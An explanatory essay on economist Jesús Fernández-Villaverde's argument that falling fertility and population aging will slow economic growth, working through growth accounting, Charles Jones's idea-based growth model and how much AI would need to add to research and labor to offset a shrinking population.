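# Jesús Fernández-Villaverde on whether AI can offset falling fertility and population aging

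## Who is Fernández-Villaverde, and why does he think falling fertility will slow growth?

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde is a Spanish-born economist at the University of Pennsylvania who argues that births are falling faster than official figures show, and that economies will grow more slowly as a result. He holds the Howard Marks Presidential Professorship of Economics and directs the Penn Initiative for the Study of Markets, according to the biography printed with his essay *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026). Most of his work is in macroeconomics. Deseret News (2024) lists his fields as monetary policy, business cycles and the economics of technology, and describes falling births as a more recent interest. But his 2001 doctoral dissertation already dealt with why families have fewer children as countries move away from farming. He uses AI in his research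 and expects it to ease the adjustment to a smaller population without undoing the decline. He ended one lecture by saying, "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning," as the journalist Derek Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Deep learning is the technique behind today's AI systems.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if a given year's birth rates held at every age. In the United States it is about 1.57. Replacement level is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. It is about 2.1 in rich countries, rather than 2.0, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. More children die young in poor countries, so the worldwide figure is slightly higher.

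A population keeps growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because large older generations are still alive. Demographers call this population momentum. Fernández-Villaverde gave Thompson the example of a couple with one child. The couple has not replaced itself, but the family is one person larger than before as long as all four grandparents are alive, and it shrinks when they die. He says the number of children in the world has been falling since about 2012, while the total population has kept rising.

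### The fertility estimates

The fullest statement of the demographic argument is *Terra Incognita*, a survey he wrote with Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University for the *Annual Review of Economics*. They circulated it in August 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in September. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that humanity is now likely below replacement fertility, which as far as they know has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics.

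The United Nations' baseline puts world fertility in 2026 at about 2.23 children per woman, just above the world replacement level of about 2.2 that the two economists calculate. Their own fertility estimate is slightly below that level, at most 2.19, according to the Ukrainian news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. They replace the UN's projections with recent birth counts from countries including Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, and they suspect that the figures for some African countries are too high as well. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries with recent data recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Fernández-Villaverde first noticed such gaps in 2019 while collecting official Latin American birth statistics for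 a class on the region's economic history, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* in the University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three*.

A difference of a few hundredths of a child is smaller than the likely error in the data, according to the paper itself. The paper puts less emphasis on whether the crossing falls in 2025, 2026 or 2027 than on the rate having reached replacement and still going down. Fernández-Villaverde is less careful elsewhere. He told Thompson that he was "pretty sure" the year was 2023, though better data might move it to 2022 or 2024. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of November 2026, *The Luxury of Children*, he wrote that it happened "last year". The economic argument does not depend on the exact year.

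Where the decline is happening is more surprising than its date. Poor and middle-income countries account for most of the fall, and within countries it is steepest among women with less money and less schooling. In 2025, fertility was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil, all lower than in the United States. Fernández-Villaverde says that in 2001 he would have guessed 1.7 or 1.8 for Colombia today. He and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. The model separates a component that all countries share, though each may respond to it more or less strongly, from each country's own trend. The shared component peaked in 1978. They find that the countries' own trends now drive fertility down, with 219 of them negative and none leveling off.

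The paper is weakest on why fertility is falling, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick more or less admit. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it, and that expensive housing has opposing effects because it makes owners richer and renters poorer. That leaves changes in preferences and social norms, an explanation they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". Their own conjecture is "modernity itself". They suggest that a society built around large organizations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and that it has changed women's position outside the home faster than men's position inside it. Because children come in whole numbers, a modest change in circumstances can change the fertility rate substantially. If half the women in a generation have one child fewer, the rate drops from 1.8 to 1.3.

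It is hard to know what evidence would count against this conjecture. A cause as broad as modernity is also a little hard to reconcile with a model in which the recent falls are specific to each country, unless modernity reached countries at different times, which seems to be what they have in mind. The forecast depends less on the conjecture than on the more modest claim that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1 once it has fallen below that level.

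### When the population peaks, and whether births are only late

Fernández-Villaverde expects world population to peak around 2055. The paper puts the peak at about 9 billion people in 2056, compared with about 10.3 billion in 2084 in the UN's baseline. The forecasts differ partly because they start from different figures and partly because they make different assumptions about how far fertility will recover. The think tank AEI points out that, for countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN's medium scenario has fertility rising gradually to 1.4 births per woman by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound, with fertility staying near 1 in East Asia and around 1.2 in Latin America. He describes his forecast as matching the UN's low-fertility scenario, in which population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053.

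The main doubt about all such forecasts is that births may only be delayed. The total fertility rate is based on births in a single year, so if women put off having children from their twenties to their thirties, it drops for a while even if each woman ends up with as many children as her mother had. Completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, is what matters in the long run, but nobody can compute it for today's young women for decades.

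In a 2025 Works in Progress podcast interview, *The economics of the baby bust with Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*, Fernández-Villaverde takes seriously the objection that low yearly fertility rates partly reflect postponed births, and he uses history to estimate how much. Many Scandinavian women postponed births in the 1970s and 1980s as they moved into the professions, and the yearly rate fell 0.3 or 0.4 children below completed fertility, the number women eventually had. He finds it very hard to see a larger gap anywhere in the data, because biology limits how long a woman can postpone. On that basis, the United States, then at 1.62, could finish as high as 1.9, though he expects about 1.7. South Korea's 0.7 could become 1.1 at best. Spain's rate has been between 1.1 and 1.3 for 25 years, which is too long for postponement to explain.

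Independent work by Geruso and Spears (2026), *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, supports the reply. They looked at completed family sizes instead of yearly rates and found that where these had fallen low, they had not later rebounded. So the reply is convincing for Korea or Spain, where adding 0.4 still leaves fertility far below replacement. It is less convincing for the headline claim about the world, because world fertility is only about a hundredth of a child below replacement, and adjusting for a much smaller delay than Scandinavia's would put it back above. The reply does support the claim that fertility is falling, which is enough for the economic argument.

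### The arithmetic of slower growth

The step from births to growth goes through what Fernández-Villaverde calls the basic accounting identity. Total GDP, all the output of an economy in a year, equals output per hour of work multiplied by the number of hours worked. For small changes the growth rates therefore add up:

growth of total GDP = growth of labor productivity + growth of labor

His example is the United States around the year 2000. Productivity grew at about 2% a year, as it had on average for over a century, and hours worked grew at about 1%, so the economy grew at about 3%. If hours worked instead shrank by 1% a year after a long spell of low fertility, the economy would grow at 1% with the same productivity growth. He had already argued in a 2021 essay for Public Discourse that this makes downturns worse, since an economy that averages 3% growth still grows by 1 or 2% in a weak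 year, while one that averages 1% stagnates or shrinks.

The identity is true by definition, but the 2% is an assumption that can be disputed. In the podcast, Fernández-Villaverde says that growth would be "at most" 1%, because he suspects that fewer people will also find fewer new ideas, which would slow productivity growth too.

Even if each worker's output still rises by 2% a year, Fernández-Villaverde worries that slower growth in total GDP will make it harder for governments to meet commitments they have already made, chiefly public debt and pensions. He agrees that income per person is the better guide to how well people live, but governments have to pay for these commitments out of total GDP. If a country owes 100% of its GDP and runs a deficit of 3% of GDP, its debt ratio holds steady when the economy grows by 3%. If the economy grows by only 1%, the government has to cut the deficit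 to 1% to stop the ratio from rising. Pensions and health care make this worse, because people live longer while the number of workers falls. Raising the retirement age slows the fall in the workforce but doesn't stop it.

How binding such promises are depends on politics. In 2004 Japan tied its pension payments to the state of its population. Fernández-Villaverde said in the podcast that a recent presentation on this reform had changed his mind about why investors still lend to Japan at such low interest rates. He now thinks they are aware of the demographics but expect Japan to muddle through. He is "somewhat less optimistic" about Spain, Italy and Mexico, where he doubts that governments could win the same consent, so he regards Japan as a best case.

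### Japan, divided by its workers

Japan also prompted his research on the subject. In 2019 a well-known economist gave a seminar at Penn arguing that Japan had never recovered from its financial crash of the early 1990s, and describing the monetary policy that would fix this. Fernández-Villaverde did not see how a crash could still be holding an economy back almost thirty years later. During the talk, he opened a public database and divided Japan's GDP by the number of people aged 15 to 64 instead of the whole population. By that measure, Japan no longer looked worse than most other rich countries.

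Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, turned this into a systematic comparison of the G7 countries and Spain from 1991 to 2019. (The *European Economic Review* published the paper in 2025.) GDP per working-age adult is a rough measure of how productive workers are. It counts everyone of working age, employed or not, and so shows how much an economy gets out of the people who could be working. These are the average growth rates for five of the eight countries, in percent a year:

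| | Total GDP | GDP per person | Working-age population | GDP per working-age adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.83 | 0.76 | −0.54 | 1.39 |
| United States | 2.58 | 1.63 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| Germany | 1.38 | 1.25 | −0.09 | 1.47 |
| France | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| Italy | 0.70 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.79 |

Japan's total GDP grew 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the United States, but its GDP per working-age adult grew only 0.26 points more slowly. Italy is the only country in the sample that still performs poorly on the second measure. For Japan to match American growth in total GDP with its shrinking workforce, output per working-age adult would have had to rise by 3.12% a year, nearly double the American rate. Fernández-Villaverde concludes that most of the literature on what went wrong in Japan, and on what its central bank should have done, was trying to explain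 a gap that demography already explains.

Many Japanese work past 64, so the measure counts their output as if younger people had produced it. When the three economists extend working age to 69, the gap with the United States widens to only 0.37 points. For output per hour worked, the gap is 0.27 points. Output per employed worker grew much more slowly in Japan, at 0.65% a year against 1.49% in the United States. More Japanese of working age took jobs over the period, but average hours per worker fell by about 0.6% a year, which this last measure does not adjust for.

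The paper also reports that Japan's output per working-age adult grew slightly more than America's from 1998 to 2019, by 31.9% in total compared with 29.5%. This result is more striking but calls for some caution. Fernández-Villaverde explained at a Hoover Institution seminar, *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2024), that he chose 1998 by working back from 2019 until the two countries were level. Starting in 1998 also leaves out the worst years after the crash. The figures from 1991 are the fairer test, and they are enough to support his argument.

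At the same seminar, the economist John Cochrane objected that no single one of these measures is the right one. He said that someone who wants to know how many aircraft carriers a country can afford should look at total GDP. Fernández-Villaverde agreed, and his own claims about pensions and debt commit him to that view. He also agreed that similar growth rates can hide different levels. Japan's workers have roughly kept pace with America's without catching up, and he sees no catching up among rich countries since the 1980s.

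Japan fits the accounting identity well. Its workforce shrank, productivity kept rising, and total growth was low but positive. Japan is weaker evidence about what happens to productivity when the whole world ages. The growth model that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fit to the data assumes a constant rate of technological progress for each country and does not explain what drives it.

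## Why would fewer people mean fewer ideas, and what would AI have to do about it?

Japan's productivity could keep rising while its workforce shrank, probably in part because Japanese firms can use ideas that people in other countries discover. If the whole world's population shrinks, no other country can make up the difference, and Fernández-Villaverde expects productivity growth to slow. He raised this concern in his 2021 essay for Public Discourse and explained his reasons in a July 2023 Mercatus Center podcast interview with the economist David Beckworth, *Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde on Demographic Trends, Recent Macroeconomic Developments, and AI's Implications*.

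Fernández-Villaverde began with the fact that Americans start fewer firms than they used to. His explanation, which he credits to the economist Hugo Hopenhayn, is that 28-year-olds are as entrepreneurial as they were thirty years ago, but there are fewer of them. If one in every hundred young people founds a firm, a generation three-quarters the size founds three-quarters as many firms. He prefers this simpler explanation to the taxes or regulation that many people blame.

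He applies the same proportion to exceptional talent, so a generation of 1 million is a third as likely to produce a great soccer player as a generation of 3 million. He thinks great minds now matter more, because "everything that is in some sense obvious has already been invented." His graduate students keep bringing him ideas for papers that somebody else wrote in the 1990s. He called himself "relatively pessimistic" about growth because ideas are getting harder to find and fewer young people are looking for them.

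These examples are about a smaller generation, which is a milder problem than a population that keeps shrinking. A country with a third as many births produces a third as many great players, but it keeps producing them. Having fewer ideas each year would end growth only if the number of people kept falling, and the argument for that needs a model.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, built a model linking population to ideas. In *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), he thanks Fernández-Villaverde for comments and cites his work on how birth and death rates fell in 186 countries. According to that paper's citation index, Fernández-Villaverde cites it in *The Wealth of Working Nations*. He doesn't name Jones in the podcast, but he follows the same line of reasoning. Beckworth made the connection himself in the Macroeconomic Policy Nexus' *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy*, using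 Jones for the link between people and ideas and Fernández-Villaverde for the consequences for public debt and safety nets. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also single out slow growth among the economic effects of low fertility. In their concluding remarks, they add that AI could change "all of this", but they are discussing population trends there.

### Jones's model of a shrinking population

In an idea-based growth model, living standards rise because people discover ideas that everyone can use at once. Jones explained in a San Francisco Fed talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, while one new idea can make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people have looked for them.

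Call the stock of ideas A and the population N. In the simplest version of the model, output per person equals A, so total output is A times N. Everybody works and looks for ideas at the same time, so N is the whole population. If a constant share of people were researchers, N could equally stand for their number. Ideas grow at the rate

g = α · N^λ · A^(−β)

where α is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to having more people. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and if it is lower they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones takes a value of about 3 from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which is a steep rate: once A has doubled, the same number of people make it grow only an eighth as fast.

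Suppose first that the population grows at a steady rate n. For g to stay constant, N^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that λn = βg. Long-run growth is therefore

g = λn / β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1%, living standards grow by a third of a percent a year, far below the 2% that the United States has averaged. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) report Jones's explanation for the difference in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. Most of the growth over the past 75 years came from more education, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can keep increasing forever.

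Now let the population shrink at the rate η. The growth equation implies that the quantity A^β increases each year by an amount proportional to N^λ. If N falls by 1% a year and λ is 1, every addition is 1% smaller than the one before. Such additions have a finite sum, in the same way that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never passes 2. If g₀ is today's growth rate, the stock of ideas after t years is

A(t) = A(0) · [1 + (βg₀/λη) · (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

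As t increases, the term with e vanishes and A approaches a ceiling of (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β) times its present level.

If β = 3, λ = 1, growth is 2% today and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9. People would never become twice as rich as they are now, and total output would eventually shrink along with the population. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. In his own example, productivity growth starts at 1% and income levels off 60 to 90% above today's. A population decline of 1% a year is toward the fast end of what he considers realistic.

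Jones also explains why a smaller population wouldn't benefit for long from inheriting more machines and buildings per person. These wear out at 3 to 5% a year or more, faster than the population falls. When his model lets families choose how many children to have, a society that corrects its low fertility soon enough can return to steady growth, but after a long enough delay even the best policy may leave it in the trap.

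### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Some economists reject the premise behind β. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms get more patents per unit of research input than they used to, and that patents are about as closely correlated with productivity growth as they were four decades ago. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case for general readers and suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

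Even if this objection is right, income still has a ceiling, but a much higher one. Jones also solves the model with β = 0, where past discoveries don't make new ones harder. Growth then depends only on how many people are looking for ideas, so it still falls toward zero as the population shrinks. With income growing 2% a year today and the population shrinking 1% a year, income levels off at about 7.4 times its present level instead of 1.9 times. Few people would call stagnation at that level an economic crisis.

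I think the objection matters more for AI.

If growth is missing because firms fail to sell or spread what they invent, adding researchers, human or artificial, won't restore it.

### How much AI would have to add

Research effort is all the work that goes into finding new ideas, whether done by human researchers or by AI in their place. The simplest way to add AI to Jones's equation is as a multiplier on each person's effort. The table applies the formula to five cases, all with β = 3, λ = 1 and initial growth of 2% before AI adds anything. Each figure is the stock of ideas, and so income per person, as a multiple of today's.

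| Research effort | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year with population | 1.39 | 1.70 | 2.24 | Grows 0.33% a year |
| Stays constant | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.91 | Grows ever more slowly, with no ceiling |
| Shrinks 1% a year with population | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.69 | Ceiling of 1.91 |
| AI doubles it once, then it shrinks 1% a year | 1.54 | 1.79 | 2.05 | Ceiling of 2.35 |
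| AI adds 4% a year, population takes away 1% | 1.48 | 2.00 | 3.40 | Grows 1% a year |

For the first few decades, a one-time doubling of research effort produces more ideas than the AI that improves steadily. But it raises the ceiling on ideas only from 1.91 to 2.35, the same as halving the rate of population decline would. The AI that adds 4% every year removes the ceiling, because total research effort then grows by 3% a year and ideas grow a third as fast. So for growth to continue at a steady rate, AI has to keep improving faster than the number of researchers falls.

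Even that may not be enough for the pensions and debts that worry Fernández-Villaverde. In the last row, income per person grows by 1% a year while the population shrinks by 1%, so total GDP eventually stops growing. To keep ideas growing at 2%, research effort would have to grow by 6% a year, so AI would have to add 7%. Six of those seven points make up for ideas getting harder to find, and only one makes up for the shrinking population.

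These numbers somewhat weaken the argument that fewer people will mean fewer ideas, because most of the slowdown would happen even with a constant population. After fifty years, income per person is only about 6% lower with a shrinking population than with a constant one. The shrinking population is also about 40% smaller by then, so the loss of workers reduces total GDP over that period far more than the loss of ideas does. One assumption behind the table is pessimistic, which is that from today human research effort grows no faster than population. Countries could still move more of their people into research for some decades.

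### Bottlenecks and full automation

Whether AI can keep adding to research effort depends on which parts of research it can do. Suppose a project takes ten hours of analysis and ten hours of laboratory work, and neither can replace the other. An AI that does the analysis instantly lets the same researchers finish twice as many projects. Making the AI a thousand times faster adds nothing more, because each project still takes ten hours of laboratory work. This is the one-time doubling in the table, which doesn't remove the ceiling.

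The laboratory work in this example is a bottleneck task. AI cannot automate it, and it limits output however cheap the other tasks become. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work, research effort would rise tenfold, and the ceiling on income would rise to about 3.9 times today's level. To keep adding 4% a year to research effort indefinitely, AI would have to keep cutting the human share of the work by about 4% a year. Once that share stops falling, research effort again shrinks with the population.

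Charles Jones had studied such limits earlier, in a 2019 book chapter with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones about what happens to growth when AI automates the production of goods and then of ideas. The three stressed that bottlenecks can hold growth back, so growth may stay steady even if the production of goods is almost fully automated. But they also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

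Fully automating research removes people from the growth equation. Research effort then depends on how many machines the economy can run, and new ideas make the economy richer, which pays for more machines. Even then, with λ = 1 and β = 3, growth accelerates only if machine effort rises by more than 3% for every 1% increase in the stock of ideas. If it rises by less, growth slows. Automating goods production as well makes this threshold much easier to reach, because machines can then build more machines without workers.

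Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to quantify this using American data. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even though existing machines kept improving at their historical rates. That supports the point about bottlenecks, since most of the growth came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines that did the same tasks. They call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they obtained it by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they warn that the numbers may change.

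Their forecasts depend heavily on how closely AI follows earlier automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, which is best read as growth too fast for the model to describe. In a February 2026 presentation, Jones and Tonetti also considered a case in which people always perform some tasks, and growth slows in the long run, as it does in the laboratory example.

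### Early simulations and Jones's own view

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira had already examined in January 2024 whether AI could avert the empty planet outcome. In their simplest model, AI makes each researcher more productive but doesn't itself improve through research. Growth can then explode only if the population increases, and growth collapses if the population falls. In another model, AI adds to the number of researchers, and the outcome depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In a third, AI helps researchers build on past discoveries. From simulations with American data, they conclude that AI alone may not speed up the discovery of ideas indefinitely, and that explosive growth would need an unlikely combination of parameters.

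Their conclusion is less discouraging than it sounds, because they define explosive growth as 30% a year or more. AI could fall far short of that and still offset a population decline of 1%. They also set aside artificial general intelligence as science fiction, which looks dated now that AI systems do original research. As a result, they never consider machines that do all of a researcher's work, in which case population would stop mattering.

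Jones has become more optimistic. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects bottlenecks to delay the large gains. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, concludes that the effect on total growth may look modest even for a couple of decades.

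In his talk at the San Francisco Fed in September 2025, Jones described giving an OpenAI model a problem about optimal population that takes him an hour or two to solve at the whiteboard. It returned the right answer in five minutes. He said that it also made mistakes and had not yet learned to ask the right questions, but he expected it to do so within about five years. He thought managing companies would take much longer to automate.

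Jones didn't discuss falling population in that talk, but his pessimistic scenario is relevant to it. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet, none of which raised the rate for long. He suspects that each new technology only kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find. AI may do the same for another fifty years, which he considers the worst case. In that case, AI would offset a slowdown without visibly changing the growth rate.

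## What does he say AI can and cannot replace?

Fernández-Villaverde grew more hopeful about AI between 2023 and 2026, though he still expects a shrinking population to cause some losses that AI will not reduce. At the end of their Mercatus Center interview in July 2023, Beckworth asked him whether AI and robots could raise productivity enough to make up for fewer workers and fewer ideas. Fernández-Villaverde doubted it for two reasons.

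Fernández-Villaverde said rich countries already make televisions, computers and cars so well that making them better would add little to growth. People now spend their money on restaurants, health care and education, and he didn't see much scope for AI to improve a meal out. He also said that statisticians measuring GDP record health care at roughly what it costs, so if AI makes it cheaper, GDP goes down. He compared this to bank tellers, whose work counted toward GDP until cash machines took it over. He accepted that people would be better off, and he thought economists should reconsider how they define GDP.

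### Restaurants, health care and education

Economists call a version of the first argument Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Industries where productivity hardly grows take up a growing share of total spending. Suppose 30% of workers make things that AI could make without them, the other 70% provide services that AI can't provide, and people want the two in fixed proportions. If AI takes over all of the first group's work, those workers can move into services, and the economy produces 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much as before. Spread over thirty years, that adds about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, and the extra growth then ends.

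Output grows much more if AI can also do some of the service work. If AI does a third of that work, people do only 47% of the original work, and output rises to 2.14 times its old level. That adds about 2.6% a year to output over the same thirty years.

So the argument depends on how much of a nurse's, teacher's or cook's job AI can do, and Fernández-Villaverde said little about that. On health care, he went straight to the measurement problem, which arises only if AI makes care cheaper. Restaurants are the only service for which he argued that AI has little to offer, and there he asked whether AI would make the meal better for the diner. When workers are scarce, it matters just as much whether a restaurant can serve the same meal with fewer staff, and software that takes orders and plans purchases could help.

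The service tasks that people still do would be the bottleneck. If AI and robots eventually automate nearly all such tasks across the economy, growth could exceed 5% a year, as Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford since the end of June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the paper.)

### Cheaper care and measured GDP

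The second argument mostly confuses spending with real output. Statisticians measure real output by removing the effect of price changes. If AI halves the price of a scan and patients have as many scans as before, spending on scans halves but the real output of scans stays the same. Patients can spend what they save on something else, and staff no longer needed for scans can help produce it, so real GDP goes up.

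Fernández-Villaverde's argument is stronger for services without a market price. Statisticians often measure the output of public hospitals and schools by what they cost to run. If AI lets a public clinic treat the same patients with five doctors instead of ten, its output measured by cost halves. But if the other five doctors find work elsewhere at the same pay, total GDP is unchanged. The statistics then leave out a real improvement, which is a smaller problem than the fall in GDP he described. GDP would fall only if the doctors stayed out of work or took worse-paid jobs.

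Cheaper health care would also help with the problem that worries him most. Governments pay for much of old people's care. If a government spends 8% of GDP on this care and AI lowers the cost by a quarter, it saves 2% of GDP a year. A country with debt of 100% of GDP has to cut its deficit when its growth slows from 3% to 1%, and this saving would cover the whole cut.

### What machine learning cannot find out

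Earlier in the 2023 interview, Beckworth asked whether AI could let a central planner do the job of markets, and Fernández-Villaverde said no. For six years he had assigned Penn's economics graduate students to jobs as teaching assistants. A spreadsheet could do the assigning, but it was hard to learn who taught well and who wanted which class. The students had a reason to lie, since a small advanced class is a much nicer job than an introductory course with 500 students. He argued that machine learning finds the best solution once somebody has the data, but doesn't get people to reveal it.

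He added that people can't put much of what they know into words. His mother once correctly ranked three white shirts by price but couldn't explain how. His "strong prior" was that machine learning would never capture such knowledge well enough to run a planned economy, though he said it was "advancing so fast" that he might be wrong.

The point about lying still seems right, and faster computers don't change it. The shirts are a weaker example, because a machine-learning system can learn to rank shirts from enough examples with their prices, without anyone explaining the rule. This matters beyond planning, since skilled workers, including researchers, rely on judgment they can't fully explain.

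### From 2024 to 2026

He was still skeptical in November 2024, when he recorded a Hoover Institution podcast with the economist Jon Hartley. He complained that people who had thought about how demographics affect growth tended to answer "artificial intelligence", as if it were now "the solution to everything". He found it very difficult to see the largest economies growing very fast in 2050, given the demographic trends.

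In February 2026 he returned to Beckworth's podcast and talked about AI for nearly fifteen minutes. The show notes of Macro Musings (2026) list artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly any mental work a person can) and AI's role in global demographics as topics, but they don't summarize his views.

By May 2026 he was more positive. When Thompson asked how AI and falling fertility would interact, Fernández-Villaverde said that if computers and robots can do many jobs and the economy grows as a result, this will help pay for Social Security and make the transition "much easier". He called himself "a bit of a techno-optimist", but he thought the two trends interact less than people sometimes think, because AI can't replace everything that disappears when a place loses its people.

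In 2023 he thought AI might make people better off without raising GDP, but in 2026 he thought it might well raise GDP and worried instead about losses that GDP doesn't measure. He didn't tell Thompson what had changed his mind, or whether he still believed his two earlier arguments.

The remark about AI in *Terra Incognita* (August 2026) is that it might change how many children people have, which is a separate question from whether it can do the work of people who are never born. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick don't say in their concluding remarks how AI would change fertility, or in which direction.

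AI could affect fertility through education, an idea that would fit his other views. He told Thompson that an "educational arms race" keeps people in school longer, so they form families later and expect each child to cost more. AI might ease that pressure if it made long degrees less valuable, but it could worsen it if parents came to believe that only the very best students would find good jobs. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick treat AI as a reason for uncertainty and conclude that, on current evidence, very low fertility is the "new new normal".

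### Workers

AI's contribution is easiest to calculate for workers. If hours worked shrink by 1% a year, productivity must grow by 4% a year for the economy to keep growing at 3%. That is twice the 2% that Fernández-Villaverde gives as the long-run American average. After thirty years, an hour of work would have to produce 3.2 times as much as today, compared with 1.8 times at 2% growth.

The table measures the task another way, by how much of the work AI would have to do. It assumes that hours worked by people fall 1% a year, that productivity would grow 2% a year without AI, and that AI adds to growth only by doing work in place of people.

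| Total GDP growth | Productivity growth needed | Share of all work that AI does after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | None |
| 2% | 3% | 26% |
| 3% | 4% | 45% |

AI would have to do about a quarter of all work by the 2050s just to replace the workers lost to falling fertility and aging. It would have to do nearly half to restore the growth that Americans had around 2000.

In the Works in Progress interview, Fernández-Villaverde said that the data contain nothing like productivity growth of around 4% a year for thirty years, though he was talking about Japan and not AI. He was discussing an economist's claim that better monetary policy would have made Japan 70% richer today, which he said would have required that much growth. His figure looks a little high. Going by the growth rates in his own paper on Japan, a bit over 3% would have been enough. His remark can also only apply to countries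 that are already rich, since he recalled in the same interview that South Korea's economy used to grow by 5 or 6% a year while it was catching up. South Korea could adopt technology that other countries had already developed. The richest economies can't do that, and 4% growth over several decades would be new for them.

Even if AI delivers such growth, it may help less with pensions than he suggested to Thompson. He described young Spaniards who are willing to pay 25% of their income to support the old, but not 50%. When workers' contributions pay for current pensions, the rate they have to pay is

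contribution rate = (pensioners per worker) × (average pension / average wage)

With two workers for every pensioner and an average pension of half the average wage, workers pay 25% of their wages to fund pensions. With one worker for every pensioner, they pay 50%. If AI then doubles wages but pensions only keep up with prices, the average pension falls to a quarter of the average wage and workers pay 25% again. If pensions double as well, workers still pay 50%.

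Actual pension systems are somewhere in between. In the United States, new retirees' benefits follow average wages, then rise only with prices. So for AI to bring the contribution rate down, governments would have to let pensions grow more slowly than wages. If most of the gains go to the owners of machines, governments would also have to tax those gains, because payroll contributions come out of wages. Any economic growth, however, makes public debt easier to carry, because the government owes a fixed sum.

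### Researchers

In the 2023, 2024 and May 2026 interviews, Fernández-Villaverde doesn't say whether AI could do the work of researchers. Beckworth's question in 2023 mentioned fewer ideas as well as fewer workers, but Fernández-Villaverde answered by talking about restaurants and health care. This is a large gap because he expects fewer young people to mean fewer ideas, and how worrying that is depends on whether AI can produce ideas in their place.

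In the Hoover Institution interview, he used the same accounting with productivity growth of 1.8%, so a shrinking workforce lowers total growth from 2.8% to 0.8%. He called it "heroic" to assume that productivity would keep growing at 1.8%, because young people do much of the innovating. If an older workforce cut productivity growth to 1.2%, the economy would grow by 0.2% on average, and he expected it to shrink in about half of all years.

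Of that total fall of 2.6 percentage points, 2 come from having fewer workers and 0.6 from less innovation. An AI that did exactly the research the missing young people would have done would therefore raise growth only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The split is rough because the 1.2% was an illustration, not an estimate. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could do far more research than those young people would have done, which would change his outlook most.

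One passing remark suggests that he wouldn't rule this out in principle. While explaining to Hartley how economists might model the way people form expectations, he said that "our brains are just deep neural networks", the kind of system behind today's AI. It would be unfair to treat this as a prediction about research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines will never be capable of some kinds of human judgment.

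### Pubs, schools and hospitals

Fernández-Villaverde is surest about the limits of AI when he talks about places. He and his wife like to vacation in a small English village whose pub recently closed because the population had declined. He told Thompson that the pub was where people met their neighbors, and asked how AI would replace that. In Philadelphia, where he lives, the school district is closing primary schools for lack of children, and neighborhoods will lose the gyms where they hold social events.

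Such losses are much larger in some places than national figures suggest. He said in the Works in Progress interview that when a country loses 10% of its people, the biggest cities may keep growing while other towns lose 30 or 40% and have to close their high school or hospital. In his father's hometown in northern Spain, where the coal mines have also shut, a two-bedroom apartment costs about 10,000 euros.

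He expects the same pattern among universities. When there are fewer applicants, Penn can fill its places by lowering its standards slightly and taking students who today would go to Penn State. Penn State then takes students from the next university down, and the universities at the bottom have nobody left to take.

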